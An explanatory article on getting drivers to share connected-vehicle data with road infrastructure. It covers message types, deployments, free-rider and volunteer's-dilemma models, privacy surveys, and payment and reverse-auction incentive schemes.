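# Getting drivers to share data with roads: rewards, reputation and collective traffic information

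## What vehicles share with roadside infrastructure

In vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) data sharing, a vehicle sends data to roadside equipment or to the road authority that runs it. Authorities use the data to time traffic signals, find crashes sooner and warn drivers of hazards they cannot yet see. V2I is part of vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), which also covers messages that vehicles send directly to one another.

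A driver whose car reports ice has usually crossed the ice already. The report helps later drivers, but the first driver has to pay for the equipment, give it attention and leave a record of where the car has been. Researchers and road authorities have tried two broad ways to address this mismatch. One is an immediate reward, meaning money, a discount or a service given at or near the time of sharing. The other is a reputation score, a number that summarises a vehicle's past conduct and affects how the system treats it later. Whether reputation can replace payment depends a good deal on what the driver has to give up, which varies with the kind of data.

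### The path of a message

Suppose a car's wheels slip on an icy bridge. Its onboard unit, a radio and computer, composes a message about the event. *Proof of Travel for Trust-Based Data Validation in V2I Communication* (Suo, Mo and colleagues, 2021) lists the time, location, severity and surroundings of an event as the details that matter for a correct decision later. The onboard unit signs the message digitally and broadcasts it, because its content concerns every vehicle in the area. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) reports that such radios work at 5.9 GHz and typically reach 100 to 500 metres, depending heavily on nearby buildings.

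A roadside unit, the radio and computer at the other end of this link, receives the broadcast and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the sender holds keys meant for authorised vehicles, but not that there is ice. Someone who has tampered with an onboard unit can still sign a false report, and Suo and colleagues treat checking the event itself in real time as the difficult step. The roadside unit can wait until other vehicles report the same ice, but this delays the warning. How long it should wait depends on how urgent the event is and how much harm a false alarm would do.

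The report then goes to the traffic management centre, the public office that collects traffic data and acts on them. In Tampa, Florida, a toll-road authority ran one of three federal pilots of connected vehicles. It carried this traffic over existing fibre along its express lanes and over wireless modems that it installed at downtown intersections, as USDOT's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in Tampa's Central Business District* (2021) describes. (USDOT is the US Department of Transportation.)

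Shared data may come back to other drivers as a warning, a signal change or a route. Roadside units near the bridge broadcast the hazard to approaching cars. Tampa's participants saw alerts in the rear-view mirror, for example when traffic ahead had backed up. At a demonstration in August 2026, Utah's transportation department showed signals giving way to emergency vehicles and giving priority to buses, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*. The centre can also draw a digital boundary around the site and plan a path for the rescue crew, and ordinary drivers who receive the warning can turn off before they reach the queue.

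The last of these shows why accuracy matters. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an attacker who reports a traffic jam that does not exist. Vehicles ahead of the attacker turn onto another road, leaving the attacker's road emptier. Other drivers slow down as they approach the reported jam, perhaps enough to cause a real one, and those who find the road clear have less reason to believe the next warning.

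In the European standard, vehicles can relay an event message from one to the next until it reaches the area concerned. The American standard attaches the event to the sender's next routine message, which travels only one hop. Many cars also send data over the mobile network to their manufacturer's servers, and the road authority depends on the manufacturer for access to that data.

### Status messages, event reports and sensor data

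Most of the messages vehicles send are status messages, which go out automatically at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. Van der Heijden and colleagues list the core contents: position, heading, speed, steering-wheel angle and vehicle size. Europe calls this the cooperative awareness message, and the United States puts the same material in the first part of its basic safety message. A single message is almost no use to a road authority, but thousands of them show where queues are forming and how fast they move, which operators need to know to adjust signals. One car's status messages, when linked, also trace its journey, so vehicles sign them under pseudonyms, temporary digital identities that they change from time to time.

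Event reports are rarer and warn of a specific hazard in a specific place, such as a crash, ice or roadworks. European rules on safety information name eight types of hazard, and the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States’ 2025 ITS reports* (2026) tracks data on each: slippery roads, obstacles or animals, unprotected accident sites, short-term roadworks, wrong-way drivers, blocked roads, poor visibility and exceptional weather. A single report can be valuable, since a centre that learns of a crash this way can send help sooner. Because people act on individual event reports, a true one does more good than a true status message, and a false one does more damage than a false status message.

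Raw sensor data are a car's readings before they are interpreted, such as camera images, laser scans and measurements of temperature or tyre grip. Suo and colleagues discuss two uses. Road authorities can use cars as moving weather stations where they have few fixed sensors, and they can combine readings from many vehicles into a shared, current map. Sharing raw data remains the least developed of the exchanges. The services now running in Europe mostly pass on finished warnings, and the European Commission places the sharing of perception data in a later generation of services.

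Roadside equipment can also collect such data. Nanjing Municipal Government's *南京市“车路云一体化”建设三年规划*, a three-year plan for linking vehicles, roads and cloud computing in the Chinese city, lists 67 lidar (laser scanner) installations and 93 cameras alongside 456 roadside units. Sensor data from one more car add little where roadside sensors already cover the road, but may be the only evidence available on a rural bridge without them. A scheme that pays every driver the same amount for the same volume of data will therefore overpay in the city centre and underpay on the bridge.

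### Three acts that all go by the name of sharing

Suo and colleagues write that connected-vehicle owners need incentives "to opt-in for V2X services and share their observations". These two decisions require drivers to give up quite different things.

Drivers first decide whether to have the equipment installed, or whether to switch it on if the car came with it. The burden falls mostly at the start, when they may have to pay for the equipment, take the car to a workshop and perhaps worry about a stranger working on it. A one-off or time-limited incentive can make up for this. Tampa offered private drivers a toll rebate for taking part and attracted 3,500 applicants against a target of 1,600, according to USDOT's case study. Students from a community college fitted the equipment in more than 1,000 vehicles, and the authority sent later software updates over the air so that nobody had to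 bring a car back.

For the evaluation, the Tampa organisers randomly divided participants, two to one, into a group whose mirrors displayed warnings and a group whose displays stayed off. For drivers in the second group, the rebate was the main personal return for carrying the equipment. The recruitment figures are good evidence that a modest discount can get equipment into cars, but weaker evidence of what drivers would accept year after year, because volunteers for a local experiment are not typical motorists and the original operating period lasted only 18 months.

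Once a driver consents to automatic collection, the car sends its status messages without further effort from the driver. But the driver loses some privacy with each trip added to the record, and one who was happy to share a commute may feel differently about a visit to a clinic. A single payment at the start is therefore a poor fit if the driver can withdraw later. The scheme has to keep offering something in return, or collect so little that there is not much to object to.

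Reporting an event takes attention when the driver has little to spare. Smartphone apps that let people tell a road agency about weather and surface conditions depend on such reports. The reward has to be tied to each report and depend on whether it is true, because drivers could otherwise earn rewards by sending false reports. However, the line between actively reporting and consenting to automatic collection is shifting. When a car detects its own wheel slip and sends the report unaided, the driver no longer has to pay attention to reporting but still gives up some privacy.

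### Deployment in 2026

Federal deployment in the United States is still at the demonstration stage. Three sites, in Arizona, Texas and Utah, share a $60-million programme, and each must demonstrate a working system before it receives money for the next phase. The USDOT announcement puts the Texas demonstration in July 2026, Utah's in August and Arizona's later in the year. The Arizona grant covers 750 physical and virtual roadside units and about 400 vehicles, all of them in transit, emergency and freight fleets, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Roadside units that use the older radio standard, DSRC, must stop operating on December 14, 2026, under rules from the federal communications regulator (FCC, 2025), and new ones use a cellular-based standard called C-V2X. A 2024 federal plan aimed to cover 20 percent of the National Highway System by 2028 and all of it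 by 2036, as Transport Topics' *DOT Safety Plan Promotes Wireless Communications on Roadways* reported.

The European Commission estimates that the European Union has about 5,900 roadside units, 3,900 of them on the trans-European road network. Services reach 32,700 kilometres of that network, although 12,000 kilometres of this depend on mobile-phone coverage alone. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council rejected a set of common rules for these systems in 2019, and that the Commission is now preparing new ones. It also finds that access to privately held safety data remains limited.

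China's "vehicle-road-cloud integration" programme is a network in which vehicles, roads and cloud platforms share data in real time (China Daily, 2025). The pilots run in 20 cities. Guo's *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点* (2026) reports figures from an industry ministry briefing of more than 60,000 smart devices of all kinds and more than 100,000 vehicles served. Only some of these devices are roadside units, which the consultancy TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) puts at just over 11,000. The same report estimates that around 4 percent of vehicles had the matching radio in 2025. Driver assistance is far more common. Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had combined steering and speed assistance by July. Most Chinese buyers are therefore getting cars that can sense the road but lack the radio to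 share that data with roadside equipment.

These totals are weak evidence of drivers' willingness to share. The vehicles in the Arizona grant belong to fleets, and the roughly 4,200 onboard units that European authorities have registered are in warning trailers, maintenance and emergency vehicles, and public transport. In both cases, an operator decides whether to share data. A Toyota engineer quoted in Traffic Technology Today puts the number of equipped vehicles on European roads at 2.5 million, but their owners presumably got the radio with the car and never faced the choice that Tampa's volunteers did.

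### Five terms and an icy road

The arguments about rewards and reputation rely on a few terms from game theory and mechanism design, and one example can illustrate them all. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mechanism design works out rules that lead such choices to a desired result.

Ana and Ben drive through the same valley on icy mornings. Ana reaches the bridge first and Ben reaches the hill first, so each could warn the other. Sending a report costs the sender €1 in attention and privacy and saves the other driver €3 in delay and risk. A *payoff* is a participant's total benefits minus costs after everyone has chosen.

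| | Ben reports | Ben stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana reports** | Ana €2, Ben €2 | Ana −€1, Ben €3 |
| **Ana stays silent** | Ana €3, Ben −€1 | Ana €0, Ben €0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. In this case, the equilibrium is for both drivers to stay silent. If Ben stays silent, reporting costs Ana €1 and earns her nothing. If Ben reports, Ana does better by staying silent and taking the €3. Both would prefer the top left corner, where both report, but neither can reach it by changing only their own choice.

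If the road authority now pays €1.50 for each report, reporting leaves the sender €0.50 better off whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to report. But a false report of ice on a dry morning also earns €0.50. The rule therefore lacks *incentive compatibility*, the property that honest behaviour is each participant's best choice. If the authority pays only after a maintenance crew has confirmed the ice, a false report loses the sender €1 while a true one still gains €0.50, so honesty is the best choice whether or not there is ice.

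Suo and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that universal cheating is not a Nash equilibrium of their voting scheme when each vehicle settles on a single course of action. If every vehicle cheated, at least one would gain by acting differently. This does not by itself make honesty the best choice for every vehicle.

A scheme has *budget balance* if it pays out no more than it takes in. Two confirmed reports cost the authority €3, which it can raise by charging Ana and Ben €1.50 each on every icy morning, whether or not they report. When both report, each pays €1.50, receives €1.50, spends €1 on reporting and gains €3 from the other's warning, for a payoff of €2.

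*Individual rationality* requires that each participant expects to do at least as well by joining as by staying out. If outsiders get no warnings, staying out is worth nothing and the scheme meets this condition. But if the roadside unit warns every approaching car, Ana can stay out, pay no fee, send no reports and still gain €3 from Ben's. The scheme then fails the condition, even though the fee, the payment and the check on honesty are unchanged. A public road authority can hardly withhold an ice warning from a driver who has not paid.

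## Why a driver may not share without a reward

When a roadside unit warns every approaching car, drivers who have never sent a report get the same warning as those who send one every morning. Economists say people *free ride* when they benefit from what others provide and contribute nothing themselves. Arguments for rewarding drivers usually rest on the assumption that drivers will free ride if they can. This assumption is reasonable for some kinds of traffic data but doubtful for others.

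### The free-rider argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The information reaches everyone, including drivers who share nothing. In economists' terms the benefit is not *excludable*, because nobody can withhold it from those who do not contribute.
2. One driver's data barely change the information that the same driver gets back.
3. Sharing costs the driver something, whether effort, money or privacy.
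4. Drivers weigh only their own gains and losses.

If all four conditions hold, each driver does better by not sharing, whatever the others do. When everyone reasons this way, nobody shares, even if the information's benefits would have far outweighed the burden of sharing it.

Suppose that reporting a broken-down van takes a driver 5 seconds, and that the warning saves each of 1,000 later drivers half a second. Together they save 500 seconds, a hundred times as long as the report took. Ten later drivers would be enough to save the 5 seconds the sender spent. But the sender has already passed the van and saves nothing. Even a sender who came back the same way and saved half a second would lose 4.5 seconds overall.

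Suppose that 1,000 regular users of a road each come across one such hazard a month, and that all of them report it. Each driver spends 5 seconds reporting and saves half a second from each of the other 999 reports, for a net saving of 494.5 seconds a month. A driver who stops reporting still saves 499.5 seconds, so she gains 5 seconds. The same is true of every other driver, but if they all stop, each loses the 494.5 seconds. Ana and Ben faced the same choice on their icy mornings, but Ana would soon notice if Ben stopped reporting, whereas nobody here would notice one missing report in a thousand.

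The result depends heavily on the warnings reaching everyone. If the road authority could restrict them to contributors, a driver who stopped reporting would save 5 seconds but lose 499.5. The carmaker BMW Group describes a road-safety initiative like this, in which those who share safety data receive safety services in return. But the company also announced that it would give its own hazard data to anyone without licence fees, including people who contribute nothing.

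Drivers gain little from sharing their own data, for reasons that depend on the kind of data. A driver who sends an event report has already passed the hazard. A driver who sends status messages benefits from a better picture of traffic but adds almost nothing to it. Suppose speeds on a road vary from car to car with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The average speed of 100 cars then has a typical error of 1 km/h (10 divided by the square root of 100). Adding a 101st car reduces the error to 0.995 km/h, an improvement no driver could detect on their own trip.

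### Start-up problems and volunteer's dilemmas

Low participation may reflect a *start-up problem* rather than free riding. In a start-up problem, sharing brings a driver nothing until enough others have joined. Suppose a traffic centre needs data from 50 cars an hour to publish reliable travel times, which it sends only to cars that share. Sharing takes 5 seconds a trip, and the travel times save 20. A driver who joins when ten cars are sharing loses 5 seconds a trip, while one who joins when sixty are sharing gains 15. "Nobody shares" and "everybody shares" are both Nash equilibria, so the authority needs to pay drivers only until the numbers pass 50. Under free riding, drivers drop out when the payments stop.

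*Public Perception of the Collection and Use of Connected Vehicle Data* (Acharya and Mekker, 2021) starts from the concern that connected vehicles cannot deliver their full benefits until enough of them are on the road. The problem is worst for warnings sent directly between cars, since both cars need a radio. If 4 percent of vehicles have one, as TechInsights estimated for China in 2025, the chance that two randomly chosen cars both do is 0.16 percent. A roadside unit helps because a single equipped car can report to it, and the authority can then put the warning on a sign that every driver sees. This makes warnings more useful while few cars have radios, but it also lets drivers free ride by reading the sign without sharing any data.

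Economists can tell the two apart by modelling how a participant's gain from joining changes as others join. In a start-up problem, the gain rises. Wang, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Fostering Data Collaboration in Digital Transportation Marketplaces*, model a case where it falls. A city asks several mobility companies, such as ride-hailing firms, for data on vehicle movements. Each company decides whether to share and how much random noise to add to protect its customers and business secrets. Its payoff is its gain from better-managed traffic minus its loss of privacy, which grows as the data become more accurate. One company's data also help its rivals, and each further batch is worth less than the last. Under these assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that a company gains less from joining when others have already joined.

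They also prove that "nobody shares" cannot be an equilibrium if at least one company would gain by sharing alone. They consider this condition realistic because data on 10 percent of vehicle trajectories are enough to estimate the state of traffic. A large ride-hailing firm might hold that many, and its whole fleet would benefit from the improvement. A private driver has only one trajectory to share and one car that would benefit, so the result gives little reason to expect drivers to start sharing unprompted.

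In a *volunteer's dilemma*, one report is enough and everyone who could send it would benefit, but each waits for somebody else to do it. Suppose several commuters pass a fallen branch in the morning and will pass it again in the evening. A single report gets the branch cleared and saves each of them 20 seconds, but takes the sender 5 seconds. A commuter who was sure that nobody else would report the branch would do so, because reporting saves more time than it takes. In the earlier example, the sender saved at most half a second, so reporting was not worthwhile even if nobody else would do it.

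If the commuters cannot coordinate, then in the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each reports with a probability that makes reporting and waiting equally worthwhile. Reporting yields 15 seconds for certain, while waiting yields 20 seconds multiplied by the chance that somebody else reports. The two are equal when the chance that all the others stay silent is one in four. A report therefore becomes less likely as the number of commuters grows. With two commuters, each reports 75 percent of the time, and the branch goes unreported about 6 percent of the time. With ten, each reports only 14 percent of the time, and the branch goes unreported 21 percent of the time.

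| | Best choice if nobody else shares | Best choice if everybody else shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Free riding** | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| **Start-up problem** | Stay silent | Share |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | Share | Stay silent |

Paying for the first confirmed report would resolve the commuters' dilemma cheaply, because the authority would pay once per hazard instead of once per witness. The model fits real roads imperfectly, though, because one volunteer is not enough when a roadside unit waits for a second or third report before it broadcasts a warning.

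### Disclosure as a cost

The 5 seconds in the example don't account for what a report reveals about its sender. *Engaging the Crowd in Sensing for Smart Mobility* (Van den Boogert and Ding, 2023) uses a standard account of such decisions, the privacy calculus, in which people disclose personal information when they expect the benefits to exceed the loss. The loss depends on who receives the data and what they might do with them, so a record of a journey may do no harm if it goes to an ambulance service but cost the driver money if it goes to an insurer.

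*Digital roads and data ethics* (Song, Potoglou and colleagues, 2025) reports on UK workshops about connected motorways, where participants raised concerns about third parties, the consequences of data collection and people not knowing that it was happening. The workshops had 20 participants, so they cannot show how common these concerns are. The concern about third parties has some basis, since General Motors has reached settlements over its sale of drivers' data.

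De Jong (2019) tried to put prices on these losses in *Road-user participation in vehicle-data sharing systems*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The thesis used a stated-choice experiment, in which people choose among hypothetical options. Respondents considered a system that would send data from their cars to the Dutch government for traffic management. Each saw 12 versions of the system and said whether they would take part. The versions differed in whether the system tied trips to a personal account or used a new identifier for each road, which extra sensors it used, who else received the data, whether drivers could switch it off, and how much it paid (€0, €20, €40 or €60 a month).

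De Jong then fitted a logit model. Each feature adds to or subtracts from a score *V*, and the probability of taking part is e^*V* / (1 + e^*V*). The most basic system, with no extras and no payment, scores 1.014, which corresponds to 73 percent participation. Passing data to third parties subtracts 2.458, and participation drops to 19 percent. A payment adds about 0.0198 per euro, so €60 a month raises participation to only 44 percent. Dividing 2.458 by 0.0198 gives the payment needed to offset the effect of third-party sharing, about €124 a month.

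| Feature | Compensation required (€ per month) |
|---|---|
| Passing data to unnamed third parties | 124 |
| Tying all trips to a personal account | 34 |
| Recording acceleration and braking | 13* |
| Counting the vehicles the car passes | 2* |
| A switch to turn collection off | −13* |
| Passing data to emergency services | −16 |
| Passing data to researchers | −19 |

*\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level.*

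A negative figure means that respondents liked the feature and would accept that much less money. Even so, they cared a good deal about privacy. If a driver values time at €12 an hour, the 5 seconds in the free-rider example are worth less than 2 cents. For someone who makes 60 trips a month, €34 comes to just over 56 cents a trip. On figures like these, drivers would lose more from a scheme that ties every trip to a name than they would gain from its quicker reporting.

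The €124 figure is the least reliable in the table. The highest payment offered in the experiment was €60, so the estimate comes from extending a straight line to about twice that amount. Participants were also not told who the third parties were or what they would use the data for. De Jong treats the figure as a maximum, because European data-protection law would require a specific purpose and the driver's consent. The safer finding is that no version with third parties attracted a majority, even at €60.

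The order of the questions also mattered. De Jong randomly assigned some respondents to see the three unpaid versions first, and they agreed to 47 percent of them. The others saw all 12 versions in random order, so many saw a paid version before an unpaid one, and they agreed to 33 percent of the unpaid versions. De Jong concludes that a new scheme might recruit better at first by not mentioning money. If the effect is real, an authority that pays drivers for a while and then stops could end up with fewer participants than if it had never paid. But the statistical test treats each person's three answers as if they came from three people, which overstates how certain the result is. Two of the three unpaid versions also involved third parties, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the kind of scheme that drivers find acceptable.

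All these figures come from 98 people whom de Jong recruited mainly through personal contacts and on campuses. Two-thirds were men, and 83 percent had higher education, compared with 23 percent of the Dutch population. The ranking of the features is probably more reliable than the euro amounts.

### Larger and newer surveys

Acharya and Mekker surveyed 2,400 American adults between November 2020 and February 2021. They listed ten uses for vehicle data and asked respondents to tick those for which they would be comfortable sharing each of eight types of data with a transport organisation.

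| Use of the data | Would share speed data | Would share trip data, including location |
|---|---|---|
| Information for drivers | 39% | 29% |
| Reducing congestion | 26% | 19% |
| Research | 19% | 19% |
| Enforcing traffic laws | 19% | 13% |
| Charging fees based on use | 11% | 9% |

Acharya and Mekker found that respondents' answers grouped by how the data would be used, not by type of data. Someone willing to share speed for roadside assistance tended to be willing to share location for it too. Respondents also preferred uses with a visible benefit to drivers over the more diffuse aim of reducing congestion, roughly as the free-rider argument predicts.

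The percentages are low partly because of the survey's format. For speed data, respondents ticked an average of 2.5 of the ten listed uses, and anyone who stopped after ticking two counts as unwilling to share for the other eight. Only 5 to 11 percent, depending on the type of data, said they would not share it for any of the listed uses.

The Delft results fit this pattern better than they first appear to. Respondents hardly reacted to the two extra sensors, which changed the type of data collected. They reacted to who would receive the data and whether their name was attached. Huang and Qian (2025), in *Consumer Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Data Privacy in Automated Vehicles*, also found that the type of data and how often it was collected had no significant effect on which automated vehicle people chose, while the price of privacy protection, data ownership and storage location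 did.

Huang and Qian also identified two groups of consumers. One was relaxed about data privacy, or tired of thinking about it, and even disliked cars that collected nothing. The other distrusted automated vehicles and wanted them to collect only location data, or no data at all. If drivers divide in a similar way over sharing with roads, an average such as €34 a month may describe hardly anyone. Paying every driver that amount would overpay the relaxed group and might still fail to persuade the other.

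Effort matters more when people have to do something to share their data. In a choice experiment with 125 people on collecting traffic data by smartphone, van den Boogert and Ding found that the effort required was a main factor in willingness to share. The risk of re-identification mattered least of the factors tested, although 47 percent of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy. The low weight given to this risk seems inconsistent with the €34 that the Delft respondents wanted for having trips tied to an account. Perhaps people react more strongly to a named account than to an abstract risk, but neither study tested this.

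Two German surveys found very different levels of willingness to share mobility data. The internet industry association eco reports in *60.8 percent of respondents reject the release of their mobility data* that most of 2,500 people surveyed would not share such data with providers, even for a personal or community benefit. Only 8.6 percent looked favourably on sharing to save money. Yet bidt's *Improving Road Transport and Public Transport by Providing Mobility Data* reports that 89 percent of 1,005 people surveyed by Bitkom, another German industry association, would provide anonymised information about their journey to work to improve transport. The two questions differ in the recipient, the purpose and the promise of anonymity, so the answers are not necessarily inconsistent, but a planner's forecast could depend heavily on which survey it used.

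Computer&Automation's *Bitkom figures on autonomous driving by 2030* reports that 85 percent of respondents favoured a legal obligation to provide vehicle data for traffic management, although 55 percent wanted this only for anonymised data. A driver who would free ride when sharing is voluntary can support such a law without contradiction. In the example of the 1,000 drivers, each driver loses 5 seconds by sharing voluntarily, but a rule that makes everyone share leaves each of them 494.5 seconds better off.

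De Jong warns that the participation rates could be inflated, because people can say yes in a survey without having to share any data, and those who dislike sharing may decline to answer. A single survey answer also cannot show whether a driver would still be sharing a year later. And no version of the Delft system specified how many others would take part, so respondents never had to choose whether to contribute when they would get the benefit anyway, which is the choice at the centre of the free-rider argument.

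Answers also depend on what respondents know. Cai and Xiong (2022), in *Effects of Knowledge and Experience on Privacy Decision-Making in Connected Autonomous Vehicle Scenarios*, surveyed 381 American vehicle owners. They asked some of them to identify what a company could infer from the data in each scenario, such as a driver's income from photographs of the road. Those who were then shown the correct answers became more cautious about sharing data for safety features. Those who only guessed perceived more risk but did not change their decisions. People who say they are willing to share, but have not thought about such inferences, may therefore become less willing once a scheme is in the news.

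### Testing the premises

The premise that sharing takes effort is the easiest to dispute. Status messages go out automatically, and cars now detect many hazards themselves. BMW Group, for example, offers data on wet or icy roads, poor visibility and stalled vehicles, all gathered by sensors in its fleet. If reporting takes no time instead of 5 seconds, even a selfish driver has no reason to withhold a report, unless it reveals something the driver would rather keep private.

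That condition is easiest to meet for a single report of wheel slip sent under a changing pseudonym. It is harder to meet for continuous status messages, which can be used to trace a whole journey. Raw camera images can also capture passengers and passers-by. Automation doesn't help with hazards that a car cannot recognise and a person has to report, or with the cost of equipment that the driver must first buy or have installed.

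Drivers' goodwill is evidence against the premise that they weigh only their own gains. Two-thirds of the Delft respondents accepted an unpaid version that tied their trips to a personal account and shared the data with emergency services and researchers but not with third parties. They may have valued sharing with emergency services out of self-interest, since they might need an ambulance themselves. Their support for sharing with researchers is harder to explain that way, and de Jong had expected them to view it negatively. All six people de Jong interviewed beforehand also said that better traffic would be reason enough to share.

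A driver needs very little goodwill to send a report that helps many people. In the example, a driver who values a stranger's second one-hundredth as much as their own would count the 500 seconds saved as 5, enough to make up for the trouble of reporting. The same driver has almost no reason to add a 101st stream of status messages, because the combined benefit to everyone else is so small. Goodwill therefore motivates drivers to report events on busy roads more than to share routine data, unless they share out of habit or principle without weighing the benefits.

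Drivers' willingness to share without a reward also depends on who receives the data. Only 17 percent of the Delft respondents accepted an unpaid version that passed data to third parties but not to emergency services or researchers. Appeals to the public interest may not increase willingness much. De Jong told a random half of the respondents about the expected benefits to traffic and safety, and this made no measurable difference overall, although younger, female and highly educated respondents seemed more receptive.

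The third objection is that many drivers will free ride but that this doesn't matter. De Jong cites a 2010 study by Herrera and colleagues, who suggested that phones carried by 2 to 3 percent of drivers could provide accurate traffic measurements. Even the 10 percent that Wang and colleagues mention is well below the 19 percent of Americans who would share trip data to reduce congestion. To estimate speeds and queues on a main road, an authority may be able to rely on the drivers who mind sharing least. In that case, because one driver's data barely change the traffic picture, a driver who withholds them does little harm.

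The sharers still have to be on the right roads, though. If 3 percent of vehicles share data, a road carrying 2,000 vehicles an hour has one sharer a minute, which is plenty for following a queue. A rural road carrying 40 vehicles an hour has about one every 50 minutes. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. In the Delft experiment, people who drove more were less willing to take part, so 3 percent of drivers could make up less than 3 percent of the traffic.

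A small share of cars works much less well for event reports. If 3 percent of cars send reports, an average of 32 others will reach a new patch of ice before one of them does. That takes about a minute on the motorway but most of an hour on the rural road, where each additional driver who shares shortens the wait noticeably. A report there is still worth rewarding. If it saves each following car half a second, the next ten cars make up for the sender's 5 seconds within 15 minutes, and an early warning might also prevent a crash. But goodwill alone is less likely to produce the report than on a busy road. A driver who values a stranger's time at one-hundredth of their own would count the 20 seconds saved in an hour as only 0.2 seconds.

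## Payments, toll rebates and insurance discounts

A payment rewards drivers only if they share data, while a warning broadcast to every car benefits them whether they share or not. Payment doesn't rely on goodwill, and it works even if nobody else takes part. But the buyer, a road authority or a company, has to decide how much to pay and for what, and usually knows little about how much each driver minds giving up the data.

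### A fixed price per data point

AlSagabi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks*, treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The buyer moves first and announces a payment *c* for each data point (a location with a time), the number of points *f* that each car sends per minute, and the number *s* of independent servers that receive them. Each car sends each point to a server picked at random, so no single server sees the whole journey. Drivers then decide whether to join. Driver *i* joins if

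*c* × *f* > *e*ᵢ × *L*(*f*, *s*)

The left side is what the driver earns per minute. On the right, *L* is the privacy loss, which runs from 0, where someone spying on a server learns nothing about the route, to 1, where the spy can retrace all of it. The driver's privacy sensitivity, *e*ᵢ, converts that loss into money. Put another way, a driver joins if *e*ᵢ is below *cf*/*L*. If *F*(*x*) is the share of drivers whose sensitivity is below *x*, then *V* × *F*(*cf*/*L*) of *V* drivers take part. The privacy loss is

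*L* = 1 − exp(−((12.447 + 0.1) × *f* + 10) / *s*)

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

AlSagabi and colleagues derived the 12.447 from the positions of 2,927 Beijing taxis, taken at one-minute intervals over 24 hours. They thinned the trips to between one point every two minutes and one every ten, and measured how closely the thinned routes matched the full ones. The more points remained, the closer the match. They chose the 0.1 and the 10 themselves. The 10 matters a great deal, since with five servers the formula gives a car that sends nothing a privacy loss of 0.86.

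The drivers' sensitivities are also assumed. The simulation gave each of 100 vehicles a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, and the payment was in no particular currency. Participation rose with the payment and with the number of servers, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The formula shows how this works. Suppose sensitivities are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, each car sends one point a minute and the buyer pays 0.5 per point.

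| Servers | Privacy loss | Drivers who join, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 51 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 57 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 68 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 93 |

With ten servers, raising the payment from 0.5 to 0.6 increases participation from 57 drivers to 71. The buyer's bill rises from 28.5 to 42.6 per minute, or about 1.0 for each of the 14 new drivers. Each new driver receives only 0.6 of that, and the rest goes to the 57 drivers who would have joined for 0.5.

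AlSagabi and colleagues report that more frequent sending requires a higher payment per point, but their formula implies the opposite. If the cars in the ten-server example sent a point every two minutes instead of every minute, drivers' earnings would halve while their privacy loss fell only from 0.90 to 0.80. Only 26 drivers would then join. Once a spy can retrace most of a route, further points reveal little more but still earn the full price. The reported pattern would make sense if the buyer paid each driver a flat fee, because sending more often would then increase privacy loss but not earnings.

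The value of the data to the buyer is 0.99 × (1 − exp(−0.45 × *v* × *f*)), where *v* is the number of participants. The buyer's net benefit is this value minus the payments and server costs. The value levels off as data accumulate, but the payments keep growing in proportion, so at some point recruiting more drivers costs the buyer more than their data adds.

The taxi data supply only part of this formula. AlSagabi and colleagues divided Beijing into cells, each covering one area for one period of time, and assumed how much a buyer would value a given number of samples in a cell. They set the value of one sample at 0.974 and of a hundred at 0.989, so the first sample provides nearly all the value. This assumption suits a buyer who wants to know whether a road is passable, but not one who needs an accurate average speed.

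The servers also protect drivers only from the people who run or break into them. The buyer still receives all the locations and times, so adding servers doesn't limit who receives the data, which mattered a good deal to the Delft respondents.

### Letting drivers name the price

A buyer who posts one price has to guess what drivers will accept. Suppose five drivers would supply data for no less than $20, $40, $50, $70 and $100. A price of $30 attracts only one of them, while a price of $50 attracts three and costs the buyer $150, although those three would have accepted $110 in total.

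In a *reverse auction*, drivers bid to supply data and the buyer takes the lowest bids. If winners receive what they bid, a driver who would accept $20 has a reason to ask for more. A common remedy is to pay every winner the lowest losing bid. If the buyer hires three drivers and the lowest losing bid is $70, it pays $210 in all. A winner's own bid no longer affects what she receives, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. The buyer pays more than it would with a well-chosen posted price, but doesn't have to know that price in advance.

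This remedy fails if the drivers agree on their bids. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *An Incentive Mechanism for Crowd Sensing with Colluding Agents*, point out that taxi drivers can easily do so by radio or in person. A buyer with $300 could get data from all five drivers for $280 by paying each the least they would accept. If the drivers all agree to ask for $100 each, the same budget buys data from only three, and the other two earn nothing unless the group takes turns or shares the money.

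Xu and colleagues use that weak point to break up the agreement. Their auction runs over several rounds, and each round works as follows:

1. Every driver bids. The buyer keeps the lowest figure that each driver has ever bid, so nobody can raise a price later.
2. The buyer divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining rounds. This is the most that the round can cost.
3. The payment offered is the lowest bid on record or the round's whole allowance, whichever is smaller.
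4. The buyer offers this payment to as many drivers as the allowance covers, starting with the lowest bidders. If bids are equal, drivers always come in the same fixed order.

The fixed order always puts someone last. If everyone bids $100 and the money runs out after three drivers, the fifth driver can earn something only by bidding less. Dividing the budget between rounds stops the group from refusing early offers in the hope of more money in the final round.

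Xu and colleagues prove that if all drivers have the same minimum price, honest bidding is stable even when drivers can collude, and the buyer gets as much data as if she had known that price from the start. But when the budget is generous, the drivers can still bid high enough to take all of it. If minimum prices differ, as they surely do, no auction can guarantee honest bids from colluding drivers.

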